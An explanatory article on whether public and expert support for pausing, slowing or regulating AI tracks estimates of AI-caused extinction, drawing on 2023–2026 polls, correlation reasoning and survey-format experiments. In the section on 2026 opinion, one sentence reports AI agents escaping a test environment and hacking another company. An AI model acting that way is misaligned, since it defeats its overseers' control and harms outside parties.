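# Whether public and expert AI policy preferences follow their catastrophe estimates

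## What it means for policy views to follow risk estimates

Surveys about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to ask how likely AI is to kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, and whether governments or companies should slow AI down, halt it, forbid some of it, or regulate it. Pollsters have asked the public both kinds of question since 2023, and AI researchers have answered versions of both. One might expect a person's policy views to depend heavily on their risk estimates.

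Published surveys give reason to doubt that policy views follow risk estimates. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 51% of the population supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while only 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Polls from autumn 2026 show more alarm but a similar gap. 64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), while 33% see a high risk of human extinction from it (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). AI researchers show the opposite pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a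 comparable disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, yet 38% preferred faster progress and 35% preferred slower.

Whether these figures are puzzling depends on what it means for policy views to "follow" risk estimates. It could mean consistency, where the policy a person favours is a reasonable choice given their estimate. It could mean an individual-level link, where people with higher estimates want stricter policy than people with lower ones. Or it could mean response, where people change their minds about policy when their estimates change. Evidence for one of these often doesn't show whether the other two hold.

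### Catastrophe estimates

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This definition stays close to the question Grace and colleagues asked researchers. Journalists and researchers often use the looser term "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly, depending on the speaker. Its list of well-known people's estimates runs from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, partly, though surely not mainly, because people use the term differently.

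Many polls measure perceived risk or worry instead of asking for a probability estimate. Perceived risk is a rating of how harmful or threatening AI is, usually on an agree-disagree scale and often with several harms combined. Questions about worry can be read in several ways. Rethink Priorities noted that when an earlier YouGov poll asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, respondents could report how probable they found the outcome, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Verbal likelihood scales come closer to an estimate but are still ambiguous, since "somewhat likely" may mean 10% to one respondent and 60% to another. They can also make the public look far from complacent. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans in an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey called it somewhat or very likely that AI would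 destroy humanity.

Whether the public's numerical risk estimates look low can depend on which summary statistic is used. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked members of the public for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and estimated a mean of 26%, a median of 15% and a most common answer of about 1%. Only the last of these is indisputably low.

A further ambiguity, which matters more for policy, is whether an estimate already allows for what governments will do. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention"; Grace and colleagues gave no such instruction. Someone might put the risk at 20% if nobody intervenes and 2.5% under strict rules, and think there is a four-in-five chance of strict rules. Her overall estimate would be 0.2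 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 6%. In a poll that records only the 6%, she would seem relaxed about the risk but oddly strict on policy, although she supports rules because of the gap between 20% and 2.5%. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* made this objection to people who cite low forecasts as grounds for leaving AI alone, arguing that the forecasters may be predicting that regulation will arrive.

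### Slowing, pausing, banning and regulating

A policy preference is a stated view on what should be done about AI. Four options come up often, and they differ in what they would require of a developer.

Regulation allows AI development to continue under set conditions. In April 2023, for instance, Rethink Priorities asked about a federal agency that would oversee AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Slowing means development continues at a lower speed. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed slowing research so that superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would not arrive until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). A pause halts development of some kinds of AI until a set date or until developers meet a condition, such as demonstrating safety. A ban indefinitely forbids a kind of AI.

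Someone can want one of these policies and reject the rest. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 survey in which most Americans wanted AI development slowed, but very few wanted it stopped altogether. Poll questions and headlines regularly blur such distinctions. In a 2023 poll reported in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% agreed that "regulation" should actively prevent superintelligence, which is the aim of a ban, though the question used a milder word. The headline of Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* is based on a question that offered a choice between a "careful approach" and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A voter could choose the careful approach without wanting development to slow down. The view that AI is developing "too fast" is a judgement of pace rather than, strictly, a policy preference, and a person may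 hold it while distrusting every government remedy.

The overlap between supporters of different policies can be large. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. In the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% support "slow, heavily regulated" development (two options in one phrase) and 64% support an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of the sample must have backed both. These views can be consistent, since a person may want a pause now and slow, regulated work afterwards. Another combination, in the full results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), is harder to reconcile. Respondents who knew least about current AI gave their strongest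 support to heavy regulation and an immediate pause, but 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. Some of these answers probably reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say.

### Consistency

Whether a policy view is reasonable at a given probability is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe that a person expects without some policy, and *q* the chance that the same person expects with it. Let *L* stand for how bad the catastrophe would be, and *C* for everything the policy costs, such as delayed medicines or ground lost to a rival country. On an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, the person should support the policy when

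(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The estimated risk of catastrophe without a pause, *p*, matters only through its difference from *q*, the estimated risk with one. Suppose catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 and the delay from a pause as a loss of 6 (only the ratio matters). A person who puts the risk at 5% and thinks a pause would cut it to 4% gains 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which exceeds 6, so they may well support it. A person who puts the risk at 30% but thinks a pause would not reduce it gains nothing and still loses 6, so they may well oppose it. Supporting a pause despite a low estimate, or not supporting one despite a high estimate, is therefore not in itself a contradiction.

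Some opponents of a pause do believe it would fail. The US Treasury, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), objects that a pause is impossible "because the Chinese won't pause". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one half, thinks companies overstate this kind of coordination problem and could stop on their own, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The two sides may well disagree about the odds of catastrophe too, but here they disagree about *q*.

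Career choices have the same structure. Evan Hubinger gave more than a 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade while working as a safety researcher at Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, and told interviewers that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. One can find that belief self-serving, but working there is inconsistent with his risk estimate only if the belief is wrong.

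People with very different values of *p* may also reach the same verdict on a policy. Another commenter on Hanania's article argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to lower the chance by orders of magnitude. If a policy cuts either risk to a hundredth of its starting level, the gain is about 20 for the person at 2% and about 168 for the person at 17%, and both gains exceed a cost of 6. If the policy removes only a tenth of the risk, the gains fall to 2 and 17, and only the person at 17% should support it.

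Consistency is a weak test because almost anyone can pass it. If a survey records *p* but not *q* or *C*, an analyst can nearly always imagine values that make a respondent's policy view sensible. A proper test would ask each person for the probability with and without the policy, and for their view of the costs. The views of people who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero are easier to interpret. Rethink Priorities estimated in June 2023 that 13% of US adults would do so. Since no policy could lower their estimate, any of them who favour a pause must have some other reason, such as jobs, misuse or a moral objection.

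The researchers' split over pace is informative for a similar reason. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global progress would make respondents most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Respondents who followed that instruction could not have preferred faster progress out of concern that rivals would ignore a slowdown. They could still have thought that slowing down would not make AI safer, or that its benefits were worth the risk.

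### The individual-level link

Most published poll results are toplines. A topline is the share of a whole sample that gives each answer to one question, and two toplines side by side cannot reveal whether the same people are behind both. Imagine 100 respondents, of whom 20 think an AI catastrophe likely and 50 support a pause. Those totals are compatible with very different publics:

| Pause supporters among the 20 who think catastrophe likely | Pause supporters among the other 80 | Correlation |
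|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | −0.5 |

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two things go together across people. At 0, knowing someone's catastrophe estimate doesn't help predict their policy view, at least with a straight line. At 1, the two rise together perfectly, and a negative value means that one tends to be lower where the other is higher. In the first row, everyone who thinks catastrophe is likely wants a pause, yet most supporters of a pause don't think catastrophe is likely. The link between two views can therefore be strong even when the overall percentages of people who hold them differ.

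In April 2023 data, Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause was higher among people who thought extinction within fifty years was more likely, and among those who worried more about AI or expected more harm from it generally. Extinction beliefs were also positively associated with support for regulation modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, but that association was not robust.

Testing for a link requires a survey that asks the same people for their catastrophe estimates and their policy views. It usually also requires a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several predictors at once. A regression coefficient is the average difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in one predictor, among people who are alike on the other predictors in the model. For example, suppose the outcome is support for a pause on a scale from 0 to 100, the other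 predictors are age, sex and party, and the coefficient on the catastrophe estimate is 0.2 per percentage point. People who put the risk at 30% will then score on average 4 points higher than people of the same age, sex and party who put it at 10%.

When comparing people with different catastrophe estimates, the result depends heavily on which other characteristics are held constant. If the model controls for worry about AI, the coefficient on the catastrophe estimate may shrink towards zero. This could mean that the estimate never mattered, but it could equally mean that high estimates make people worry and worry makes them want a pause. In the second case, controlling for worry removes the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

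Random error in the answers also weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that is not random error, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.64, a true correlation of 0.5 would be observed as 0.28. If people are partly guessing at the odds of extinction, the true correlation may be fairly strong even when the observed one is weak. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, can instead inflate the correlation, because respondents who do this will agree both that AI is dangerous and that it needs restricting.

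### Response

Even a strong, well-measured link between catastrophe estimates and policy preferences doesn't show that changing the estimates would change the preferences. Distrust of technology companies may lead people both to give high odds of catastrophe and to want strict laws. If they were persuaded that the odds were lower, they might want the laws just as much. Attitudes may also influence estimates, if people who already dislike AI give a high number to express that dislike.

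The best way to test whether policy views respond to catastrophe estimates is an experiment in which researchers give randomly chosen participants information that shifts their estimates, then compare their policy views with those of participants who did not receive it. Even then, the information may affect policy views by another route, such as by making companies look reckless. Surveys that question the same people over time are the next best test. Successive polls of new samples are weaker because they can show average risk estimates and average policy support rising together without showing that any individual changed on both.

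Kestin and Soares's study illustrates the difficulties. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, before and after a talk in which Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median catastrophe estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean, calculated from band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

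Both measures moved in the same direction, but the study had no comparison group, and its participants had chosen to attend an event about AI extinction. Agreeing with a statement about priorities is also not the same as supporting a pause or a law, as Rethink Priorities cautioned when it used the same statement in its June 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares report how changes in people's estimates correlated with their confidence and prior familiarity, but not whether those changes correlated with changes in how people ranked the problem. Because 93% already agreed with the statement before the talk, agreement could not have risen much even if it did follow risk estimates.

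## US polls on slowing AI and on extinction

In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems. Within weeks, Rethink Priorities and the polling company YouGov had both asked Americans about a pause and, in the same questionnaires, about extinction. Rethink Priorities paid for its own polls, and YouGov named no outside client for its polls.

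### Rethink Priorities in April and June 2023

Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, report the first of the two Rethink Priorities polls. They recruited 2,444 adults on 14 April through Prolific, an online pool of people who take surveys for money. To predict what all US adults would answer, they estimated how answers vary with age, sex, education, party and similar traits, then used census data on how common each combination of traits is. This can correct for a sample with too many graduates, but not for opinions peculiar to people who join survey pools.

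In the survey's pause question, respondents read that some technology leaders had signed the letter and others took a different view. An estimated 51% of adults would support the pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. A larger share, 70%, wanted a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration to regulate AI, while 21% did not.

The same public was mostly calm about AI. As noted earlier, expectations of extinction were low (9% within ten years, 22% within fifty). Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Most people (72%) worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. On balance, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm.

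Respondents might have hidden their fears to avoid seeming irrational, so Elsey and Moss also asked them to guess what share of the public considered extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The theory is that people report embarrassing views more freely when they attribute them to others. The median guess was 13% and the mean 18%, both above the 9% who held the view themselves. The gap may reflect some under-reporting, or respondents may simply have misjudged public opinion. Even if the true share were 18%, it would be only about a third of the share that backed a pause.

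In early June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled another 2,407 adults about a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Respondents also gave a percentage chance of extinction by 2100, with the mean of 26% and median of 15% given earlier. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

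The median describes the typical American better, but a 15% chance of extinction is not negligible. Take the illustrative stakes used earlier, with catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 and a pause as a loss of 6. Someone at 15% who thought a pause would remove a tenth of the risk would gain 15 from it, more than the loss of 6, and so should support it. The answer format also affects how low the public's estimates look, since 66% chose "not at all likely" in April but only 13% answered zero in June.

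### YouGov's test of three wordings

YouGov first polled adults about the pause in early April 2023. Of 20,810 respondents, 69% supported it and 13% opposed it. The question mentioned the letter's signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", but included no opposing argument. To see whether this had inflated support, YouGov ran a second poll on 7–11 April and randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question.

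| What the question included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proposal for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 57% | 22% |
| The proposal, the signatories and their fears (the original wording) | 61% | 19% |
| All of that, plus critics' claims that the letter overstated the risks and threatened large benefits | 60% | 20% |

Support for a pause varied by at most four points between versions of the question. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect among the versions it tested, and the result shows that the majority for a pause did not depend on a one-sided question. But only about 330 people saw each version, so chance alone could produce a gap of around seven points between two of them, and the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

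The difference was bigger where the wording stayed the same, with the original question drawing 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. In the first poll, respondents reached the pause question after one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the second, they reached it after questions about the end of humanity from AI and from eight other causes. If thinking about extinction made people want a pause, the second order should have raised support, but support was lower. This is weak evidence, since the second poll also came later, after the first burst of publicity for the letter, and covered only citizens.

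YouGov's respondents sounded far more worried about extinction than Rethink Priorities' did, with 44% saying AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But YouGov set no time limit, and its respondents also readily rated other causes as likely. A quarter said the same of an alien invasion, and 62% of an act of God. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% said they were concerned about AI causing it, although anyone concerned about that should also have been concerned about the end of the human race in general. YouGov noted that naming a cause seems to prompt people to report concern. Many respondents were probably forming a view on the spot.

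Later that summer the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned YouGov to poll 1,001 voters. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges inelligenciától* (2023) reports that 83% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The public looks both alarmed and cautious in this poll, but a "catastrophic event" may fall far short of extinction.

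### Opinion in 2026

The Associated Press (AP) and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted the most recent of the large polls on 24–28 September 2026. According to the AP's report in the Los Angeles Times, 64% of the adults interviewed said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents can endorse both goals without accepting any particular trade-off, so these answers are weak evidence of how much people would give up to reach them.

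The share who think AI is moving too fast does not seem to have risen sharply during the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in the center's February survey. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist*, found 71% in early May. Between that poll and the AP-NORC one, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Three polls by different organisations can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the episode changed many people's views on the pace of AI.

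The "about right" share varies more between the polls. It was 19% in Pew's survey, where 16% said they were not sure, and 27% in the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everyone chose one of the three substantive answers. People who might otherwise call the pace about right may be the most likely to say they don't know when given that option.

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast, though the size of the gap is unclear. The figures were 71% and 66% in a YouGov poll around the start of June, and 76% and 54% in the AP-NORC poll, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). The two polls found opposite patterns by age. YouGov found that adults under 45 were more content with the pace than older adults, whereas Pointer reports that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over in the AP-NORC poll thought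 the technology "should be slowed". However, the AP-NORC question was about AI's speed, not whether it should be slowed.

A poll by the research firm Public First for Politico is more useful here because the same people were asked about both extinction and a pause. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. A pause was favoured by 48%, while 31% favoured continued development and 22% did not know.

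The policy question offered two options, each combining a policy with a reason for it. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, one option was that AI is good enough now, so further development should pause to reduce risks. The other was to continue development for the sake of "significant benefits". Neither option fully fits someone who finds today's AI inadequate but dangerous, or someone who wants development to go on more slowly, which was the most popular choice in a CBS News poll the same week. Some of the 22% who did not know may have had a clear view that neither option captured.

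Politico's results also differ by political camp, as assigned by 2024 presidential vote. About 72% of respondents on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (summed from figures in The Blaze). Support for a pause was 58% on the left and 44% on the right. The difference in fear appears to be recent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% now.

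Yet support for a pause looks no higher in Politico's poll than in 2023, when YouGov found 57–61% and Rethink Priorities found 51%. This isn't enough to conclude that support has fallen, because the 2023 questions were about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI, and none of them made respondents choose between a pause and continued progress with significant benefits. Support for a pause may depend a good deal on the alternative pollsters offer.

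Larger majorities support regulation, as they did in 2023. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

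### What the toplines leave open

Such pairs of figures can't establish whether fear drives support, because the totals don't show whether the same people hold both views. This is true whether both figures are high or support is high and fear is low. If 70 of 100 people support a pause and 20 give high odds of extinction, support among those 20 can be anything from 0% to 100%.

For any pair of toplines, the largest possible overlap between the two groups is the size of the smaller one. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, or zero if that is negative. The ranges for four of the polls above, ignoring sampling error, are as follows.

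| Poll | Belief about risk | Policy view | Possible support among those who hold the belief | Possible support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% think extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 51% for a pause | 0–100% | 37–65% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 83% think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | 72% for slowing | 66–87% | 0–100% |
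| Politico, September 2026 | 63% see at least a moderate risk to humanity | 48% for a pause | 17–76% | 0–100% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% are concerned about human survival | 86% for safety standards | 81–100% | 48–100% |

In each row, higher support among believers means lower support among everyone else, so the top of one range goes with the bottom of the other. Each poll is therefore compatible with a positive link between belief and support, a negative link or none.

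In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% support safety standards and 73% said they are concerned about human survival, so at least 13% support standards without having said they are concerned. In Politico's poll, at least 15% see a moderate risk or worse and did not choose a pause. All of them could be among the 22% who didn't know, so the totals don't show that anyone who sees such a risk wants development to continue.

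A cross-tabulation would show whether the two views are linked. For Politico's poll, it would show what share of the people giving each answer about the destruction of humanity chose a pause, continued development or "don't know". If 70% of those who think destruction almost certain chose a pause, and only 25% of those who see no risk did, the link would be strong. Where each question has just two answers, a pollster who has published the totals need only add the level of support among people who expect extinction, and readers can calculate the rest.

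Pollsters more often publish breakdowns by age, sex and party, which are a poor substitute for comparing individual respondents' views on extinction and policy. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 data, the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, while belief that extinction was at all likely fell with age. This does not show that people who expect extinction are less keen on a pause. In Politico's poll, the left is both more fearful and more favourable to a pause, but the left-wing respondents who want a pause need not be the ones who fear extinction.

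When Elsey and Moss analysed individual answers, they found that people who thought extinction within fifty years more likely were also more likely to support a pause, the opposite of what the age pattern suggests. Their regression allowed the steps on the extinction scale to differ in size, so that moving from "not at all" to "slightly" likely could matter more than moving from "slightly" to "moderately". They then varied the extinction answer while holding worry about AI and the expected balance of good and harm at their typical levels. The model also included age, sex, party and other traits.

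That test is demanding because it excludes any effect that extinction beliefs have through worry or expected harm, yet those beliefs were still associated with support for a pause. The result does not show how many people changed their view of a pause because of their beliefs about extinction, and it comes from an opt-in sample in one month of 2023, before most Americans had heard much about the subject. But it is better evidence of an individual-level link than any pair of overall poll percentages.

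The corresponding association for regulation was too uncertain to rely on. One possible reason is that support for a federal agency also depends on how much government people want. Democrats favoured an agency more than Republicans did, whereas support for a pause did not vary by party. Elsey and Moss suggest that some respondents may have thought developers would impose the pause on themselves.

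## Experiments on how the probability question is asked

Elsey and Moss's regression could detect a link between extinction estimates and policy views only if people's estimates at least partly reflected their beliefs. Most respondents have probably never estimated the probability of human extinction before a pollster asks them to, and their answers depend partly on how the pollster asks. A question format that raises or lowers everyone's answers can change whether their policy views look consistent with their estimates, and random error can hide a link between the two.

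### Fifty-fifty answers and rounding

Much of the evidence comes from questions about people's own health and survival. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a suspicious cluster of answers at exactly 50%. The cluster disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with explicit options instead of supplying their own number. Apparently some people who answer 50 are thinking of "fifty-fifty" as a way to say they have no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, likewise treat the surplus 50s as expressions of uncertainty, not as probabilities.

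A person with no view who answers 50% to a question about extinction is counted among the most alarmed respondents. Suppose nine in ten respondents give an average of 10% and the rest write 50% because they have no idea. The mean rises to 14%, and the sample seems to include a group who expect disaster but have no particular wish to slow AI down. This could explain some of the gap between Rethink Priorities' mean of 26% and its median of 15%, though people who really do expect disaster would produce the same gap.

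Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to one of three ways of answering 18 questions, most of them about health. Some typed a number from 0 to 100, some clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and the rest clicked on a line that then magnified the area around their click. Answers of exactly 0, 50 or 100 made up 31% of the typed responses but only 5% of those on either line. Part of that gap arose because the lines recorded two decimal places, and few clicks land on exactly 50.00. After rounding to whole numbers, the shares were 32% for typed answers, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnified one. People who did worse on a test of number skills answered 50 more often.

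Despite these differences, answers in all three formats were informative. For example, people's stated chances of dying within ten years were related to their age and health. Where the formats differed on such checks, the lines tended to do slightly better. Researchers can't check extinction estimates this way because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare them with.

Discarding every 50% answer wouldn't solve the problem, because some people mean it and other answers can be uninformative too. In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, 50s account for at most 70% of the answers that the researchers identified as uninformative.

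People also round their answers to probability questions. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, note that these answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. They studied responses from 2002 to 2014 to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey. Rounding to the nearest 10 barely changes an answer for someone who believes 52%, but it turns a belief of 3% into zero. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, which should reduce this problem for low estimates. Because each person's rounding habits were fairly stable over the years, Giustinelli and colleagues could infer how coarsely a person rounds and replace the stated number with a range. For someone who always answers in tens, 10% might become 5–15%.

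### Verbal scales, percentages and odds

The two Rethink Priorities polls from 2023 suggest that question format greatly affects how likely people say an AI catastrophe is. In April, 66% of adults picked "not at all likely" on a verbal scale, yet half would have given about 15% or more if asked for a percentage in June. If opinion was the same in both months, at least 16% would have given both answers (66 + 50 − 100).

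This was not a controlled experiment, because the April questions covered ten and fifty years while the June question ran to 2100, and a longer period justifies a higher number. But people also use percentages loosely. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When an interviewer asked for her odds of human extinction from AI, she called herself an optimist and suggested about 15%.

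Karger's institute ran a more striking test, which he described to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute first asked several hundred members of the public, all college graduates, for percentages. It then returned to the same people, gave them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

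| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

Since 2% is 1 in 50, the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The researchers had changed both the answer format and the examples, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The examples probably had a large effect, because when the researchers removed the least likely ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest remaining number.

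Those respondents may have been badly calibrated, or they may have chosen a number just to convey that the risk was tiny. Percentages can lead people to do the same. The smallest nonzero answer for someone who thinks in whole numbers is 1%, and about 1% was the most common answer in Rethink Priorities' June poll. Some who gave it may believe the risk is closer to one in a million.

This makes it hard to judge whether people's policy views are consistent with their estimates. Take the earlier illustration, with catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 and a pause as a loss of 6, and suppose that a pause would remove the whole risk. A pause is worthwhile at an estimate of 2%, where the expected gain is 20, but nowhere near worthwhile at 1 in 30 million, where the gain is about 0.00003. The same person's policy view could be consistent with their estimate one day and inconsistent the next, even if they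 hadn't changed their mind about AI or pauses.

The individual-level link could be affected much less. If everyone's estimate fell but the order of respondents stayed the same, a rank correlation would not change. The medians don't show whether the order held. Ordinary correlations are more fragile, because a few answers of 20% would dominate the result when others are like 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 30 million. Analysts can reduce this problem by taking logarithms, but they then have to decide how to handle zeros.

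Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe a way to measure small probabilities that Bruine de Bruin tested with other colleagues in 2011. Everyone first answers on an ordinary scale, and only those who answer between 0% and 1% see a magnified version of that range. This reduced the number of 0% answers and made the answers better predictors of people's attitudes and reported behaviour. The method would suit extinction questions because it lets people give very low odds without suggesting them to everyone else.

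### Time limits and unprompted answers

The time frame can matter as much as the scale. In *Public opinion about existential risk*, an online study of 395 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. If a question sets no time limit, as in YouGov's 2023 poll about AI, two people with identical beliefs could reasonably give answers that differ by a factor of twenty because they assume different time frames.

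Surveys can get different answers even when they ask about similar time frames. The median estimate in this study for extinction from any cause within 100 years was 5%, a third of the 15% that Rethink Priorities found for AI alone by 2100. These figures are inconsistent, because AI can't be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined. The studies had different participants, so no one person may have contradicted themselves, but either figure could be cited as "the public's estimate".

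All of these questions prompted respondents to think about extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities tried to avoid suggesting AI by asking 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without offering any options. An estimated 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids.

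When YouGov gave Britons a list of causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI. The figure was about half as high in the later survey, although nearly everyone there named three causes and most people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked two. More picks per person should have raised the figure for AI. Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons for the gap. People may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or they may think of it unaided but worry about looking silly.

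The causes of extinction that people name don't show how probable they think each one is. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% might leave it out because three other threats seem worse, and someone who thinks AI very unlikely to end humanity might list it to fill the third space. But if few people think of AI when asked about extinction, it seems doubtful that most based their views on AI policy on a fear of extinction. They could still draw on such a fear once a pollster has raised it.

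### How much noise can weaken a link

The attenuation formula from earlier shows how much these errors could matter:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of risk measure × reliability of policy measure).

The formula assumes that the errors are random, and that the errors in one measure are unrelated to those in the other.

Researchers can estimate the reliability of a probability question by asking the same people twice within a short time. If beliefs haven't changed and both rounds are equally noisy, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (De Bresser, 2016) used two Dutch surveys that had asked the same people, typically about a week apart, how likely they were to live to various ages. The correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7. Only about 20% of the answers matched exactly,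 though the surveys used different scales. With the most generous allowance for rounding, 61–77% were compatible.

People know a good deal about their own age and health, and most know much less about advanced AI. It therefore seems reasonable to assume a somewhat lower reliability, say 0.40, for a single question about extinction. Suppose also that the true correlation between catastrophe estimates and policy preferences is 0.60, and that researchers measure policy preferences with an index (an average of several questions) whose reliability is 0.77. The observed correlation is then

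0.60 × √(0.40 × 0.77) = 0.33.

With the same true correlation, better measures of risk beliefs give higher observed values:

| Measure of risk beliefs | Reliability | Observed correlation with the policy index |
|---|---|---|
| One probability question | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Average of three such questions | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Longer index of perceived risk | 0.88 | 0.49 |

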